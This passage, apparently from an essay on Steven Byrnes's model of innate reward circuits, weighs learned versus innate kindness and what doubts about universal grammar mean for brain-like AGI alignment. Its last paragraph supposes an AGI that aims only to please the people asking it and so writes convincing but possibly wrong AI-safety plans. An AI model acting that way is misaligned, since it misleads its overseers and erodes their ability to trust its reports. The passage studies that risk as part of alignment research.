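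The example supports both the evolutionary psychologists' view that selection can produce quite specific motives and Byrnes's view that it does so through simple cues and timing. The two sides still disagree about how many such motives there are and how complicated they can be. Byrnes estimates that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, which is far from a blank slate, and that describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions.

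### Whether kindness could be learned without a drive for it

Others think prosocial values need no special drive. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge argues that a brain that learns to predict its own rewards will naturally extend those predictions to other people. A child who has learned that chocolate is good may feel some pleasure when they see a friend eating it.

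Byrnes accepts that this could happen at first but doubts that it would last. Suppose that, under the earlier learning rule, the sight of the friend starts with a predicted reward of 0.8, based on the child's own experience. Each time the child tastes nothing, the prediction falls, first to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1. The child learns that a friend's chocolate is not the child's own, and the pleasure fades. On this view, lasting sympathy requires an innate circuit that keeps supplying a reward. This conclusion assumes that the brain tells the two situations apart and keeps correcting the prediction. If it corrects the prediction slowly, or if the friend often shares, some of the pleasure could survive.

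Much of the content of morality clearly comes from culture. A related view is that children absorb kindness from their culture because kind people get a better response from others. But a smile or praise can reward only a learner that already cares about it or expects it to lead to something else it wants. In the second case, the learner would be kind only while kindness helped it get that other thing. Byrnes thinks people absorb culture largely because innate drives make them want to, and that they most readily copy people they admire.

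Byrnes's argument applies to systems that learn what to do mainly from rewards. Today's language models learn most of their behavior by predicting human text, so they can imitate kindness without a drive that rewards it. Asterisk concedes that if developers reach AGI by that route, his model of the brain may be of little use to them for safety.

### What the verdict on language changes

If the cortex contained a detailed grammar at birth, contrary to what the evidence suggests, evolution would have a way to put specific content in a predictable part of the cortex. It might have used the same method for concepts that matter to values, such as theft or betrayal, and connected rewards directly to them. In that case, engineers who copied only the brain's learning algorithm and its drives would miss part of what makes people care about one another.

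Even so, an innate grammar would be only a precedent for innate values. An innate rule about silent copies, or an operation such as Merge, contains nothing anyone could value, so a reward circuit would have nothing in it to reward. An innate moral grammar would be more useful, because a reward circuit could respond to the moral judgments it produces, but the evidence for one is weaker than that for universal grammar.

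Doubts about universal grammar therefore make this route to innate values somewhat less likely, but don't rule it out. Turner's argument holds either way, since a cortex could have some innate content and still develop its concept of death in an unpredictable place. The case for innate drives rests on evidence unrelated to language, such as newborns liking sweet tastes and isolated mice seeking company. Pinker could therefore be right about a long list of innate motives even if he is wrong about universal grammar.

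The main consequence for designers is that more depends on the reward function, because if the cortex of a brain-like AGI starts without concepts, it has no built-in idea of honesty or welfare to correct a badly chosen reward. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes an AGI that is asked for a plan to make more powerful AI safe, and whose only goal is to please the people asking with its answer. It would learn to write plans that people find convincing, and experts already disagree about which convincing plans are wrong.
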